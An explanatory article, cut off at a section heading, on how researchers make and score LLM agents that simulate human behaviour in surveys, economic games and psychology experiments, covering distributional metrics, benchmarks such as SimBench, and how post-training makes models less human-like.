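# Human alignment of LLM agents in simulation: making simulated people behave like real ones

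## What it means to align a simulated agent with people

Researchers use large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to simulate people. A model can fill in a survey as a particular kind of voter would, take a subject's place in an economics experiment, or pass on news in a simulated town. A language model in such a role is a simulation agent. In this research, human alignment means getting simulation agents to do what the people they represent would do. The word "alignment" is more familiar from AI safety, where it means getting a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The two aims can conflict, because real people make mistakes, disagree with one another and break rules that they endorse.

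### From predicting text to playing a person

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, given the text so far. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model is thus a conditional distribution p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where each x is a token. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". To produce a passage, the software starts with the researcher's text, called the prompt, draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs, and a researcher can run it a hundred times to measure the share of runs that give each answer.

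A base model is a model trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as a questionnaire would. Developers therefore train it further, for instance by rewarding responses that human raters prefer or that a program can verify. This post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. Nearly all research on simulated people uses post-trained models, as *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) points out.

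A researcher casts a model as someone by putting a persona in the prompt. The persona describes the person, in anything from a few demographic facts to a full interview. Argyle and colleagues wrote theirs in the first person. One introduced a young, upper-class white man, a conservative and a strong Republican, and stopped just before he listed four words for Democrats. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, supplied "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist". Argyle and colleagues made one such respondent for every participant in several large American surveys, thousands in all, and called the result a silicon sample. Market researchers have since adopted the idea, mainly for pretests and pilot studies. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a project by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that compared simulated and human buying intentions across 57 surveys about personal-care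 products.

Researchers build another kind of simulation agent, the digital twin, from one real person's data and expect it to answer as that person would. A user simulator plays the human side of a conversation, so that developers can test an AI assistant without recruiting users. Whole simulated societies descend from an older technique, agent-based modelling. In a traditional agent-based model, the researcher writes rules for many simple agents, puts them in a common environment and watches what patterns emerge. A model of a crowd, for example, might pull each walker towards a destination and push it away from its neighbours. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) surveys work that replaces such rules with a language model. Its examples include Smallville, a sandbox town whose agents plan their days, share news and form relationships.

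### One game, three targets

The dictator game shows why it matters what we mean by calling any of these agents aligned. One player, the dictator, receives 10 dollars and decides how much to give to a second player, who must accept. The second player cannot retaliate, so a dictator who cared only about money would keep everything. What should a simulation agent do with the 10 dollars?

A simulated agent could give the answer people approve of. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate the 11 whole-pound ways of splitting £10 in a dictator game, where one player decides the split, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm instead of a private opinion. Half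 judged a human dictator and half judged an LLM acting on a person's behalf, and both groups rated the equal split most appropriate. But people rated eight of the 11 splits less appropriate when the LLM chose them, so they apparently hold an LLM to a stricter standard than the person it acts for.

Assistants tend to meet that standard. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight of them play the game, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku, using ten neutral wordings with ten runs of each. Most centred on giving half, and when they deviated they usually gave more. Only Qwen leaned towards keeping the money with any frequency. Einwiller and colleagues suggest several causes, including a habit of treating fairness as the safe answer, and say that these are hard to separate. Their standard prompt introduced the model as a helpful assistant and did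 not ask it to be anyone in particular. The result therefore describes the models' default behaviour and does not show how well they could simulate a person.

An agent could also give the instructed answer. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) told some agents that they cared only about fairness, others only about the players' total payoff, and others only about their own payoff. The agents followed these instructions almost perfectly. With 10 dollars to divide, a fairness agent should give 5 and a self-interested agent nothing, while an agent that cares only about the total has no reason to prefer any split, since every split adds up to 10. This is useful to a researcher who wants to see what a purely selfish player would do, but it is informative about people only if they have the preferences described in the instructions.

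People differ in what they choose. Horton and colleagues used a set of two-option dictator games that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had run with human subjects in 2002. In one game, the dictator could choose 400 for each player or an unequal split with a larger total, and 52% of the human subjects chose the equal split. A fairness agent would always choose the equal split and a total-payoff agent never would, so neither instruction alone can produce 52%, but a blend of agents can. Horton and colleagues weighted the three types to fit the human choices, and on a new set of games the blend had about half the squared error of agents without a persona. *General Social Agents* (2025) also reports that human dictators divided between the two options in all but one of six games, while an uninstructed model chose the same side nearly every time.

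People give away about 28% of the money on average in dictator games, according to a 2011 meta-study by Christoph Engel that Einwiller and colleagues use as their benchmark. An agent that gave away 28% on every run would match this average but misrepresent almost everyone. The target is therefore the response distribution, the share of the group that gives each possible answer.

Behavioural alignment is the degree to which agents' responses match those of the people they represent, which here means matching the spread of human gifts. Assistant alignment aims for the approved answer, or for the one a user has legitimately instructed. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulated human behaviour, attributes the problem to assistant training, which favours a single best response even though a population gives many.

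### What people want, do and approve of

Social psychologists faced a version of this problem before language models existed. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, argued that research on norms had given confusing results because "norm" has two meanings. A descriptive norm is what most people do, while an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of.

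Their experiments on littering separated the two. In one, 139 hospital visitors returned to their cars in a garage that the experimenters had either swept clean or strewn with wrappers, cups and cigarette ends. Each visitor found a handbill under the windscreen wiper, and there was no bin. In the clean garage 11% dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 41% in the littered garage. Nobody had told the second group that littering was acceptable; they had only seen signs that others did it. When a confederate drew visitors' attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of them, the gap widened to 6% against 54%. A simulated visitor who always took the paper home would behave well but would poorly predict what real visitors do.

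Preferences are distinct from both custom and approval, since a person may want something that neither supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. An agent simulating one of these landlords has to give one answer about itself and a different one about other landlords. The encyclopedia also describes Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, in which people prefer to follow a social norm if they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. If either expectation is missing, the same person may behave differently.

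A simple formula, which Niszczota and Antoniou borrow from the economics of cooperation, shows how one shared norm can go with many different actions. Suppose the norm in the dictator game is to give 5 dollars. A player who gives a smaller amount g gets the utility

u = (10 − g) − γ(5 − g)²

The first term is the money the player keeps. The second is the discomfort of falling short of the norm, and γ measures how much the player minds. Giving 5 or more causes no discomfort, so utility is then just the money kept. The best choice is g = 5 − 1/(2γ), or zero if that is negative. A player with γ = 1 gives 4.50 dollars, one with γ = ¼ gives 3, and one with γ at or below 1/10 gives nothing, though all of them agree on what is proper. A model that always splits equally behaves as though γ were very large for everyone. The formula cannot explain the assistants that gave away more than half, because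 a gift above the norm leaves the player with less money and relieves no discomfort.

So a faithful agent must sometimes be selfish, because some of the people it stands for have a low γ. It must sometimes be rude, or at least curt and unhelpful. User simulators tend to slip back into an assistant's long, polite and cooperative turns, according to the work reviewed in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), and the assistant under test then scores better than it would with real customers. A faithful agent must also sometimes be irrational. People choose an option more often when it is presented as the existing arrangement (status quo bias), and an agent that weighed every option purely on its merits would not reproduce this bias. Psychiatrists could practise difficult cases on simulated patients, as Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) mention in *Post-training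 makes large language models less human-like*, but they would learn little from a patient who was always calm and forthcoming.

### How the meaning of "human alignment" narrowed

The use of "human alignment" to name a problem in simulation goes back to the 2023 survey by Gao and colleagues. They listed it among four challenges, alongside perceiving the environment, choosing actions and evaluating the simulation. They used the term to mean agreement with human knowledge and values, especially those of experts in the relevant field. They worried that agents without specialist knowledge would make irrational decisions. One of their examples was Med-PaLM, a medical model whose makers tuned it with guidance from practising clinicians.

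This is still close to assistant alignment. It suits a simulated doctor well enough, but a simulated patient shouldn't know what the doctor knows. Gao and colleagues note elsewhere in the survey that people make decisions with limited knowledge and limited ability to calculate, and that realistic market simulations need agents with the same limits. They also treat differences between agents as a separate task, called personalisation, but a simulation meant to match a population's behaviour has to match those differences too.

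An idea nearer to present usage was already in print. In 2022 Argyle and colleagues had proposed "algorithmic fidelity", the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human groups. They set four criteria:

- readers cannot tell the generated responses from human ones;
- readers can infer from a response the background that the prompt described;
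- the response follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content;
- ideas, demographics and behaviour go together in the responses as they do in human data.

For the first criterion, Argyle and colleagues hired 2,873 people to judge word lists like the Republican's above. The judges thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's were written by people. Passing for human is a weak test by itself, because a plausible list can still be typical of the wrong kind of voter. The fourth criterion comes closest to what researchers now mean by a match. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical threshold for sufficient fidelity. They limited their claim to groups and said it did not imply an ability to simulate a specific individual.

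Later definitions cover only behaviour, leaving out knowledge and values. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025), a study of group decisions, separates "simulation alignment", matching what people do, from "outcome alignment", reaching results that are better by some standard. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) defines behavioural alignment as the extent to which simulated subjects' decisions correspond to those of human participants. Binz and colleagues define it as behavioural similarity between models and humans, and distinguish this from alignment as safety researchers use the term, meaning compliance with human preferences and values. They find that post-training lowers behavioural alignment.

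Researchers do not yet use "aligned" consistently. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, an "aligned" model is one that has been through post-training, so it may resemble people less than a model that has not.

### Four levels of matching

With behaviour as the target, we still have to decide whose behaviour to match and in how much detail. In *From Individual to Society*, Mou, Ding and colleagues (2024) sort simulations by scale, from individuals through small groups with a common task to whole societies. They observe that simulations tend to represent each person less precisely as the number and variety of agents grow. Four levels matter for judging whether simulated behaviour matches real behaviour.

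The most demanding level of alignment for a single agent is matching one person. If a woman gave 3 dollars in the dictator game, her digital twin should give 3. The next level up is matching a group's distribution of responses. Getting every individual right guarantees the right distribution, but the reverse isn't true. Shuffling correct answers among the twins would leave the distribution unchanged but make most of the twins wrong. That may be acceptable for an opinion poll, but not for predicting what one customer will buy.

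Often a researcher cares less about either than about the effect of a treatment, meaning how much behaviour changes when the experimenter changes something. The littered floor raised littering by 30 percentage points. Simulated visitors who littered at rates of 30% and 60% would reproduce that effect but get the rates in both garages wrong. A simulation can also give plausible answers in one condition but respond wrongly to the change. In the dictator game, for example, people tend to give a smaller share as the sum grows, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a larger share in tests by Einwiller and colleagues.

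The last level is how a whole society changes over time, as each agent's action becomes part of the next agent's surroundings. A second experiment by Cialdini and colleagues suggests why this level is harder to align than it may seem. They handed leaflets to visitors at an amusement park who were about to walk down a path where 0 to 16 leaflets already lay on the ground. Fewer than one visitor in five littered when the path held one leaflet or none, and about 40% did on the most littered paths. A hidden assistant picked up every newly dropped leaflet, so that each visitor in a given condition saw the same amount of litter. In a simulated park with no such assistant, litter would accumulate, and a small error in how agents respond to a nearly clean path could decide whether the park stays clean. Even a correct final outcome doesn't prove that the agents are right, because, as *To Mask or to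 Mirror* warns, outcomes for a whole population can hide different mechanisms.

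## Deciding what to match and how to score the match

One person's answers, a group's distribution of answers and the effect of a treatment each need a different scoring method. Even for just one of these, the choice between two reasonable formulas can determine whether the agents appear to beat a blind guess.

### Scoring one person's answers

The simplest score for a digital twin compares its answers with those of the person it represents:

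accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale)

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) uses this formula in 19 preregistered studies of twins and their human counterparts. If a person answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 5, the twin is off by 1 out of a possible 6 and scores 0.83. When the answers have no order, as with a choice of party, accuracy is the share of exact matches.

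An agent can score well on accuracy without any information about the person. Suppose equal numbers of people give each answer from 1 to 5. An agent that always answers 3 is off by 1.2 on average and scores 0.70. Correlation better shows whether the twins capture differences between people, but there are two ways to calculate it. In this invented example, three people rate three statements from 1 to 7, with each twin's rating in brackets.

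| | "Honesty matters to me" | "I enjoy parties" | "I might cheat on my taxes" | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 (6) | 4 (5) | 2 (1) | 0.90 |
| Ben | 6 (7) | 5 (4) | 1 (2) | 0.90 |
| Cara | 5 (6) | 3 (4) | 3 (2) | 0.87 |
| Correlation across people | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Every twin misses every rating by exactly one point, so accuracy is always 0.83. The correlation along each row is high because the twins, like most people, rate honesty high and tax cheating low. But the correlation down each column is zero, so the twins' ratings can't be used to tell which people care more about honesty. An agent that knew only how the average person answers could therefore score very well across questions.

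*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found this pattern in real data. The twins were 68% to 72% accurate, with medium to large correlations across questions, but most correlations across people were below 0.30.

Accuracy and correlation usually judge one answer per person. A language model, however, assigns a probability to every possible answer, and log-likelihood takes these probabilities into account:

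log-likelihood = (1/n) Σ ln q(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the answer person i gave, q(yᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to it, and n is the number of answers. Values nearer zero are better. An answer with a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.69 to the sum and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6, so a model scores much worse when it assigns a very low probability to something people do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers validate simulated participants, describes the use of this score for Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on psychology experiments.

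### Scoring a group's answers

For a group, the usual measure is total variation distance (TVD). If P(k) is the share of people who choose answer k and Q(k) is the share of agents who do, then

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

This is the share of agents that would have to switch answers for the two distributions to agree.

If people divide 50%, 30% and 20% over three answers, and agents divide 70%, 20% and 10%, the distance between them is ½(0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20. A uniform guess, which gives each answer a third, is only 0.167 from the human distribution. The agents put the answers in the right order but still do worse than this uninformed guess, because they overstate the share choosing the most common answer. They also do worse on log-likelihood, scoring −1.12 compared with −1.10 for the uniform guess.

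TVD ignores how far apart the answers are. If the three answers are "never", "sometimes" and "often", mistaking a "never" for an "often" ought to count as a larger error than mistaking it for a "sometimes". Wasserstein distance allows for this by measuring how far answers would have to move along the scale. For answers one step apart,

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

where F(k) is the share who choose answer k or any answer below it. In the example the distance is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 steps, and the uniform guess is also 0.30 steps away, so the agents now tie with it. Agents who divided 70/10/20 or 70/30/0 would have the same TVD as before, 0.20, but Wasserstein distances of 0.20 and 0.40. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) uses TVD for categories and Wasserstein distance, divided by the range of the scale, for numbers.

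Both measures are stricter than a comparison of averages. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated and real answers to 22 survey questions. The simulation ranked the questions' average answers fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but the correlation for their variances was only 0.31. The simulated answers also varied too little, with a mean variance of 0.06 against 0.10 for the real ones. For 20 of the 22 questions, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two sets of answers had the same distribution.

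Better individual predictions don't always produce a better distribution. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added information to agents' profiles a little at a time and tracked accuracy and TVD. In 26% of the steps, one improved while the other got worse. On a question about immigration, one step raised the accuracy of a large Qwen model by about 9% but also raised the share of agents answering "quite good" from 35% to 44%, further from the 31% of people who gave that answer. TVD rose from about 0.20 to 0.22.

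Matching each question separately also doesn't guarantee the right relationship between the answers. Agents could reproduce national opinion on both taxes and immigration but get wrong how often each pair of views occurs in the same person. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* therefore also compares how answers to related questions are associated in the human and simulated data.

### Scoring the effect of a treatment

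The crudest score for an experiment is the share of effects that go in the same direction in agents and people. It doesn't measure whether agents correctly show no effect when a treatment doesn't work. In a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments that Hullman and colleagues discuss, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A test set therefore needs to include treatments that didn't work in people as well as ones that did.

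Researchers often compare effect sizes across studies using Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. When agents' ratings vary less than people's, d is inflated. If a treatment raises both human and simulated ratings by half a point, and the standard deviation is 1 for people but 0.25 for agents, then d is 0.5 for people and 2 for agents.

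The inflation can be severe. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested several frontier models on 25 effects and found average errors in d of 1.25 to 3.90. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large. Chiron, a model that Ye and colleagues trained partly to reproduce the spread of human answers, had an error of 0.22.

The correlation between simulated and human effects doesn't show whether the simulated effects are the right size. As *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) points out, multiplying every simulated effect by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged. The simulated effects could all be three times as large as the human ones and still correlate perfectly with them.

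The same paper shows that the human study limits how close a match anyone can demonstrate. If the human effect has a standard error SE, an independent simulation cannot establish agreement within a margin smaller than 1.645 × SE, even if it is exactly right. In the hospital garage experiment on littering, with 139 visitors divided about evenly, the standard error of the effect is roughly 7 percentage points. That experiment could therefore never confirm that a simulated effect was within 10 points of the truth.

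### Baselines and the human ceiling

A uniform guess is the weakest baseline, since almost any knowledge of people should beat it. Comparing against the same model without a persona is more demanding, and it shows how much the description of the person contributes. Wang and colleagues ran eleven models without personas, and the total variation distance (TVD) from the human distribution on party preference ranged from 0.27 to 0.72.

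A study of rich personas also needs a baseline that uses only demographics. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that a minimal demographic description was often enough to approximate a group's answers, and that personas built from people's behaviour in an unrelated dataset did not reliably improve on it. Without this baseline, a researcher might attribute an improvement to a two-hour interview when age and sex alone would have produced it. The equivalent baseline for a study of treatment effects is a simulation in which the treatment does nothing. If the human effect is small and the margin for agreement is wide, even this simulation will count as matching the human result.

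The human ceiling is at the other end of the scale. People do not answer the same question identically every time, so it seems unfair to demand that a twin always match one particular answer. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of about 2,000 people for building digital twins, participants who repeated a set of tasks matched their own earlier answers with 81.72% accuracy. The twins' accuracy was about 72%. Dividing that by the human figure gives 88%, which sounds much more impressive but reflects the same number of correct answers.

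Division raises the score of a bad agent too. If a guess that used no information about the person had an accuracy of 60% on these tasks (a figure chosen for illustration), dividing by the ceiling would turn it into 73%. It is more informative to take account of both ends:

share of the gap closed = (agent − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline)

With a 60% baseline, the twins would be just over halfway from blind guessing to human consistency. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) scores distributions in this way, using Wasserstein distance. An uninformed reference scores 0, and a score of 100 means the agents are about as close to the observed people as a second human sample of the same size would typically be.

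A twin can score above the ceiling. If someone says yes to a question 70% of the time, at random, two of their answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, but a twin that always says yes matches 70% of their answers. The twin beats the person's own consistency by predicting the typical answer and ignoring the noise. That is fine for prediction, but a population of such twins would be too uniform.

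A simulated group can be expected to match a population only as well as a same-sized sample of real people does. When Wang and colleagues drew larger samples of real respondents, the samples' distance from the full population fell towards zero. The distance for agents stopped falling at around 50 to 100 individuals. Running more agents than that makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the real distribution.

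### SimBench and the question of progress

*SimBench* applies one distributional score to 20 datasets, which include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality tests, with participants from more than 130 countries. In each test case, a model reads a question and a description of a group, then predicts the share of the group that chose each answer. The group is all of a dataset's participants in one part of the benchmark, which has 7,167 cases, and a narrower group, such as people aged 30 to 49, in the other, which has 6,343.

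The score measures improvement over the uniform guess U:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) ÷ TVD(P, U))

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores zero. The agents who divided 70/20/10 would score 100 × (1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.167) = −20. This formula is undefined when people divide evenly, because the denominator is zero. SimBench instead divides by the average distance between people and the uniform guess across the whole dataset. If that average were 0.30, the same agents would score +33. The score for one question therefore depends partly on the other questions in its dataset, and a negative benchmark score is not the same as doing worse than a uniform guess on a particular question.

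The best of the 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 in 2025, which means it closed about two-fifths of the gap between a uniform guess and a perfect prediction. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each scored about 34.5, most models scored less than 20, and ten scored below zero. Models did best on ordinary questions about opinions and attitudes. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on Machiavellianism, belief in conspiracies and ratings of jokes.

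Larger models scored higher, and within a model family each doubling in size added roughly the same number of points. More reasoning before answering made little difference. Higher reasoning effort raised o4-mini from 27.8 to 29.0, while a reasoning budget lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 40.8 to 39.5. The paper's hypothesis is that deliberation makes a model too rational to predict quick human judgements. Post-training raised scores on questions where people agree and lowered them where people are most divided.

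SimBench tests a model's predictions about a whole group rather than testing agents one at a time. Assistant models directly state the percentage of the group that would give each answer, and for base models the researchers use the probability the model assigns to each answer. A model might correctly predict that 30% of a group disagrees with a policy and still answer as a supporter when simulating each member.

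SimBench's published results stop with models from the first half of 2025, so they are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. *MIMESIS* (2026) tests newer models on a different benchmark, the SOUL-Index, whose 23 datasets cover conversation, social simulation, cognition, role play and judgement. Claude Opus 5 scored 64.9, and MIMESIS-9B, a small model trained as a user simulator, scored 65.7. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the rise from 41 to 65 doesn't show progress on SimBench, but the SOUL-Index scores do show that a small specialised model matched a frontier assistant on the same tasks.

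### Reproducing published findings

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) built *HumanStudy-Bench* to test whether experiments on agents would lead a researcher to the same conclusions as experiments on people. It reconstructs published experiments, runs them on agents and applies the original statistical tests to the agents' answers. The benchmark scores agent designs, meaning a model with its instructions and persona, so the same model can appear several times.

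In a later paper, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), the same researchers revised the scoring and tested ten models on 12 studies. They scored only the 45 hypotheses that later human research supported. They tested each model in four designs: no instructions about its role, an instruction to act as a human participant, that instruction plus demographics, and all of these plus a life story.

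Their first measure, the Probability Alignment Score (PAS), concerns whether an effect exists. It starts from the Bayes factor Λ, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. With even odds beforehand, the probability of an effect is π = Λ ÷ (1 + Λ). For people (h) and agents (a),

PAS = π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a)

The score is the probability that the two populations agree, either because both have the effect or because neither does. If the probability of an effect is 0.95 given the human evidence and 0.20 given the agents' evidence, the score is 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23. If the human study is uninformative (π_h = 0.5), the score is 0.5 whatever the agents do, so agents are not penalized for failing to reproduce noise. For hypotheses with a direction, a version with three states (positive, negative and no effect) gives a low score to strong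 effects in opposite directions.

The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) concerns size. It multiplies the correlation ρ between human and simulated effects by a penalty for getting their average or spread wrong:

ECS = ρ × 2σ_aσ_h ÷ (σ_a² + σ_h² + (μ_a − μ_h)²)

where μ is the mean of the effects and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose human effects average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and every simulated effect is exactly twice as large. The correlation is 1, but the ECS is only 0.51.

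The best PAS was 0.589, so even the best design would be expected to reach the human conclusion on only about 59% of the tests, averaged over studies. The best ECS was 0.292. When people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. When the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size. In one framing problem, people prefer a sure outcome when the options are described as gains and a gamble when they are described as losses. Agents often chose the sure outcome under both descriptions.

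Telling a model to act as a human participant did not help overall, because it raised PAS noticeably for 15 hypotheses and lowered it for another 15. Adding demographics raised average PAS by 0.034, and adding a life story left it about the same. Most of the ten models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest current models might do better.

The rankings also deserve some caution. In the first version, a mixture of answers from all ten models ranked near the bottom. After Liu and colleagues changed the scoring and some of the studies and models, a mixture did at least as well as most single models.

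### What to hold out

Researchers often fit agents to human data by choosing a prompt or adjusting a model's weights. They then need to test the agents on human data they didn't use for fitting, and their choice of test data determines what a good score means.

Agents fitted to a dictator game with 10 dollars can be tested on different kinds of held-out data. The easiest test holds out people and compares the agents with other players of the same game. Two random halves of a sample have nearly the same distribution, so agents can pass by copying the distribution of the first half. Holding out a condition, such as a game with 100 dollars, tests whether the agents respond to a change as people do. Holding out questions tests whether agents fitted to gifts also match people's answers on other topics, such as opinions about redistribution. Holding out a whole study is usually harder, because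 the wording, the participants and the treatment may all be new. Ye and colleagues trained Chiron on 63 studies and tested its simulated populations on 15 others, where it correctly predicted the direction of 90.5% of effects.

A random split is enough for a narrower claim. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Benjamin Manning and John Horton, who define a complete family of scenarios in advance, for instance by varying the number of players and the money at stake. They draw scenarios at random, using some to choose the prompts and the rest to estimate accuracy. The estimate holds for the whole family even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios, but not for games outside it.

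Memorisation is a more serious problem for wider claims. A language model's training data may include an experiment's results. The model can then reproduce the finding from memory, so its score overstates how well it would predict the results of unfamiliar experiments. Holding a study out of the fitting does not help if the study was already in the training data. Researchers rarely check for this. A review cited by Hullman and colleagues found that only one of 53 studies comparing models with people had tested predictions on novel scenarios.

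SimBench argues that its task reduces the risk of memorization, since a model has to predict a whole distribution rather than recall one answer. That argument is weaker for surveys whose percentages are published. HumanStudy-Bench uses classic psychology and economics studies that are almost certainly described in models' training data, yet its scores are low, so training on descriptions of a bias evidently does not make an agent show it.

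Memorised facts can even lower a score. Zhang and Ma asked digital twins to estimate the number of African countries, in a task where an arbitrary number normally pulls people's estimates up or down. One model's twins gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases, and the arbitrary number had almost no influence on them.

The most direct protection is to use a study conducted after the model's training data ends, or a model whose training data can be inspected. Better still, researchers can register their predictions before collecting the human answers, as *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* did for its 2026 survey. The model then could not have read the results, and the researchers could not have adjusted the prompt to fit them.

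## Choosing the underlying model

Most researchers run their simulation agents on an assistant, because assistants follow instructions and the makers of the strongest models do not release the base versions. Two large comparisons from 2026 found that base models predict human behaviour better, which suggests that an assistant is often the wrong choice. On SimBench, however, the best assistants scored well above the base models. Much of this conflict disappears once we separate two tasks, answering as one person and estimating how a group will answer.

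### How reward training changes the answers

Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, adjusts the model to raise the log-likelihood of its training text, most of which people wrote. People write plenty that is rude or mistaken, so the model has to give such text a reasonable probability. Post-training has a different goal, and its reward stage makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, so the quantity they maximise is

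average reward − β × Σ p_new(y) ln(p_new(y) ÷ p_base(y))

Here y is a response, p_base(y) and p_new(y) are its probabilities before and after training, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when training leaves these probabilities unchanged for every response.

When this total is as high as it can be, shifting a little probability from one response to another brings no gain. That requires r(y) − β ln(p_new(y) ÷ p_base(y)), where r(y) is the reward, to be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

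p_new(y) ∝ p_base(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

where ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a belief, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula and describes it as tilting the base model by the reward.

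Suppose 60% of people would accept an offer and 40% would refuse it, and the base model reproduces this split. Raters score acceptance one point higher than refusal, and β is 0.5. The odds of acceptance start at 60/40 = 1.5, and training multiplies them by exp(1 ÷ 0.5) = 7.4, to about 11, so the model now accepts 92% of the time. If raters had preferred refusal by the same margin, the model would refuse 83% of the time, although most people accept. If they had no preference, the split would stay at 60/40. Reward training therefore distorts a simulation most when raters strongly prefer one of several common behaviors.

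The formula describes the ideal end point of reward training. Developers normally start post-training with supervised instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, and this step may narrow the answers more than reward training does. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed the base model Llama 3.1 70B through the stages that turned it into the assistant Tulu 3. Each version answered questions from the World Values Survey as respondents from 12 countries, using personas of about 60 words. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers, so a ratio of 1 means the simulated answers vary as much as the human ones.

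The base model's answers were too spread out, with a ratio of 1.22. Supervised tuning cut the ratio to 0.59, and the two later stages left it at 0.64 and then 0.60. Supervised tuning also raised accuracy, but only from 50.3% to 51.2%. Always giving each question's most common answer would have scored 52.6%.

### Predicting behaviour in the laboratory

Binz and colleagues used Psych-201 to test the effect of post-training. The dataset contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments, and each record is a transcript of one person's whole session. In one example, the participant has to press one key for English words and another for invented ones, and correctly rejects "bunkpunk" but wrongly rejects "seaplane". A model that always gave the right answer would fail to predict that mistake. The researchers gave each model the transcript and recorded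 the probability it assigned to every response the person made.

Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families had better log-likelihood than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. Their average lead, in Cohen's d, was 0.11 over instruction-tuned models, 0.14 over reasoning models and 0.07 over models extended to handle images. These effects are consistent but small, as psychologists conventionally call even 0.2 a small effect.

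The gap is also growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, but post-training took away more of their ability each time. The gap was widest in experiments on reasoning and on how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's reasoning shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

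Overconfidence cannot be the whole reason that post-trained models predict people's choices less well. Overconfidence alone can lower a model's log-likelihood without changing its accuracy. In the example of the offer, if a model moved from 60/40 to 92/8, its log-likelihood would fall from −0.67 to about −1.05, but acceptance would still be its most likely answer, so it would still correctly predict 60% of people's choices. Binz and colleagues therefore also compared accuracy, using the experiments in which people choose among fixed options, and found that post-trained models were less accurate too. At least some of the time, these models must favour a different answer from the one people usually give, as happened in the example when raters preferred refusal.

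Further training does not have to make a model less human-like. Centaur, a model trained on recorded human choices, predicted behaviour in unfamiliar experiments better than its base model did.

### Games with and without a history

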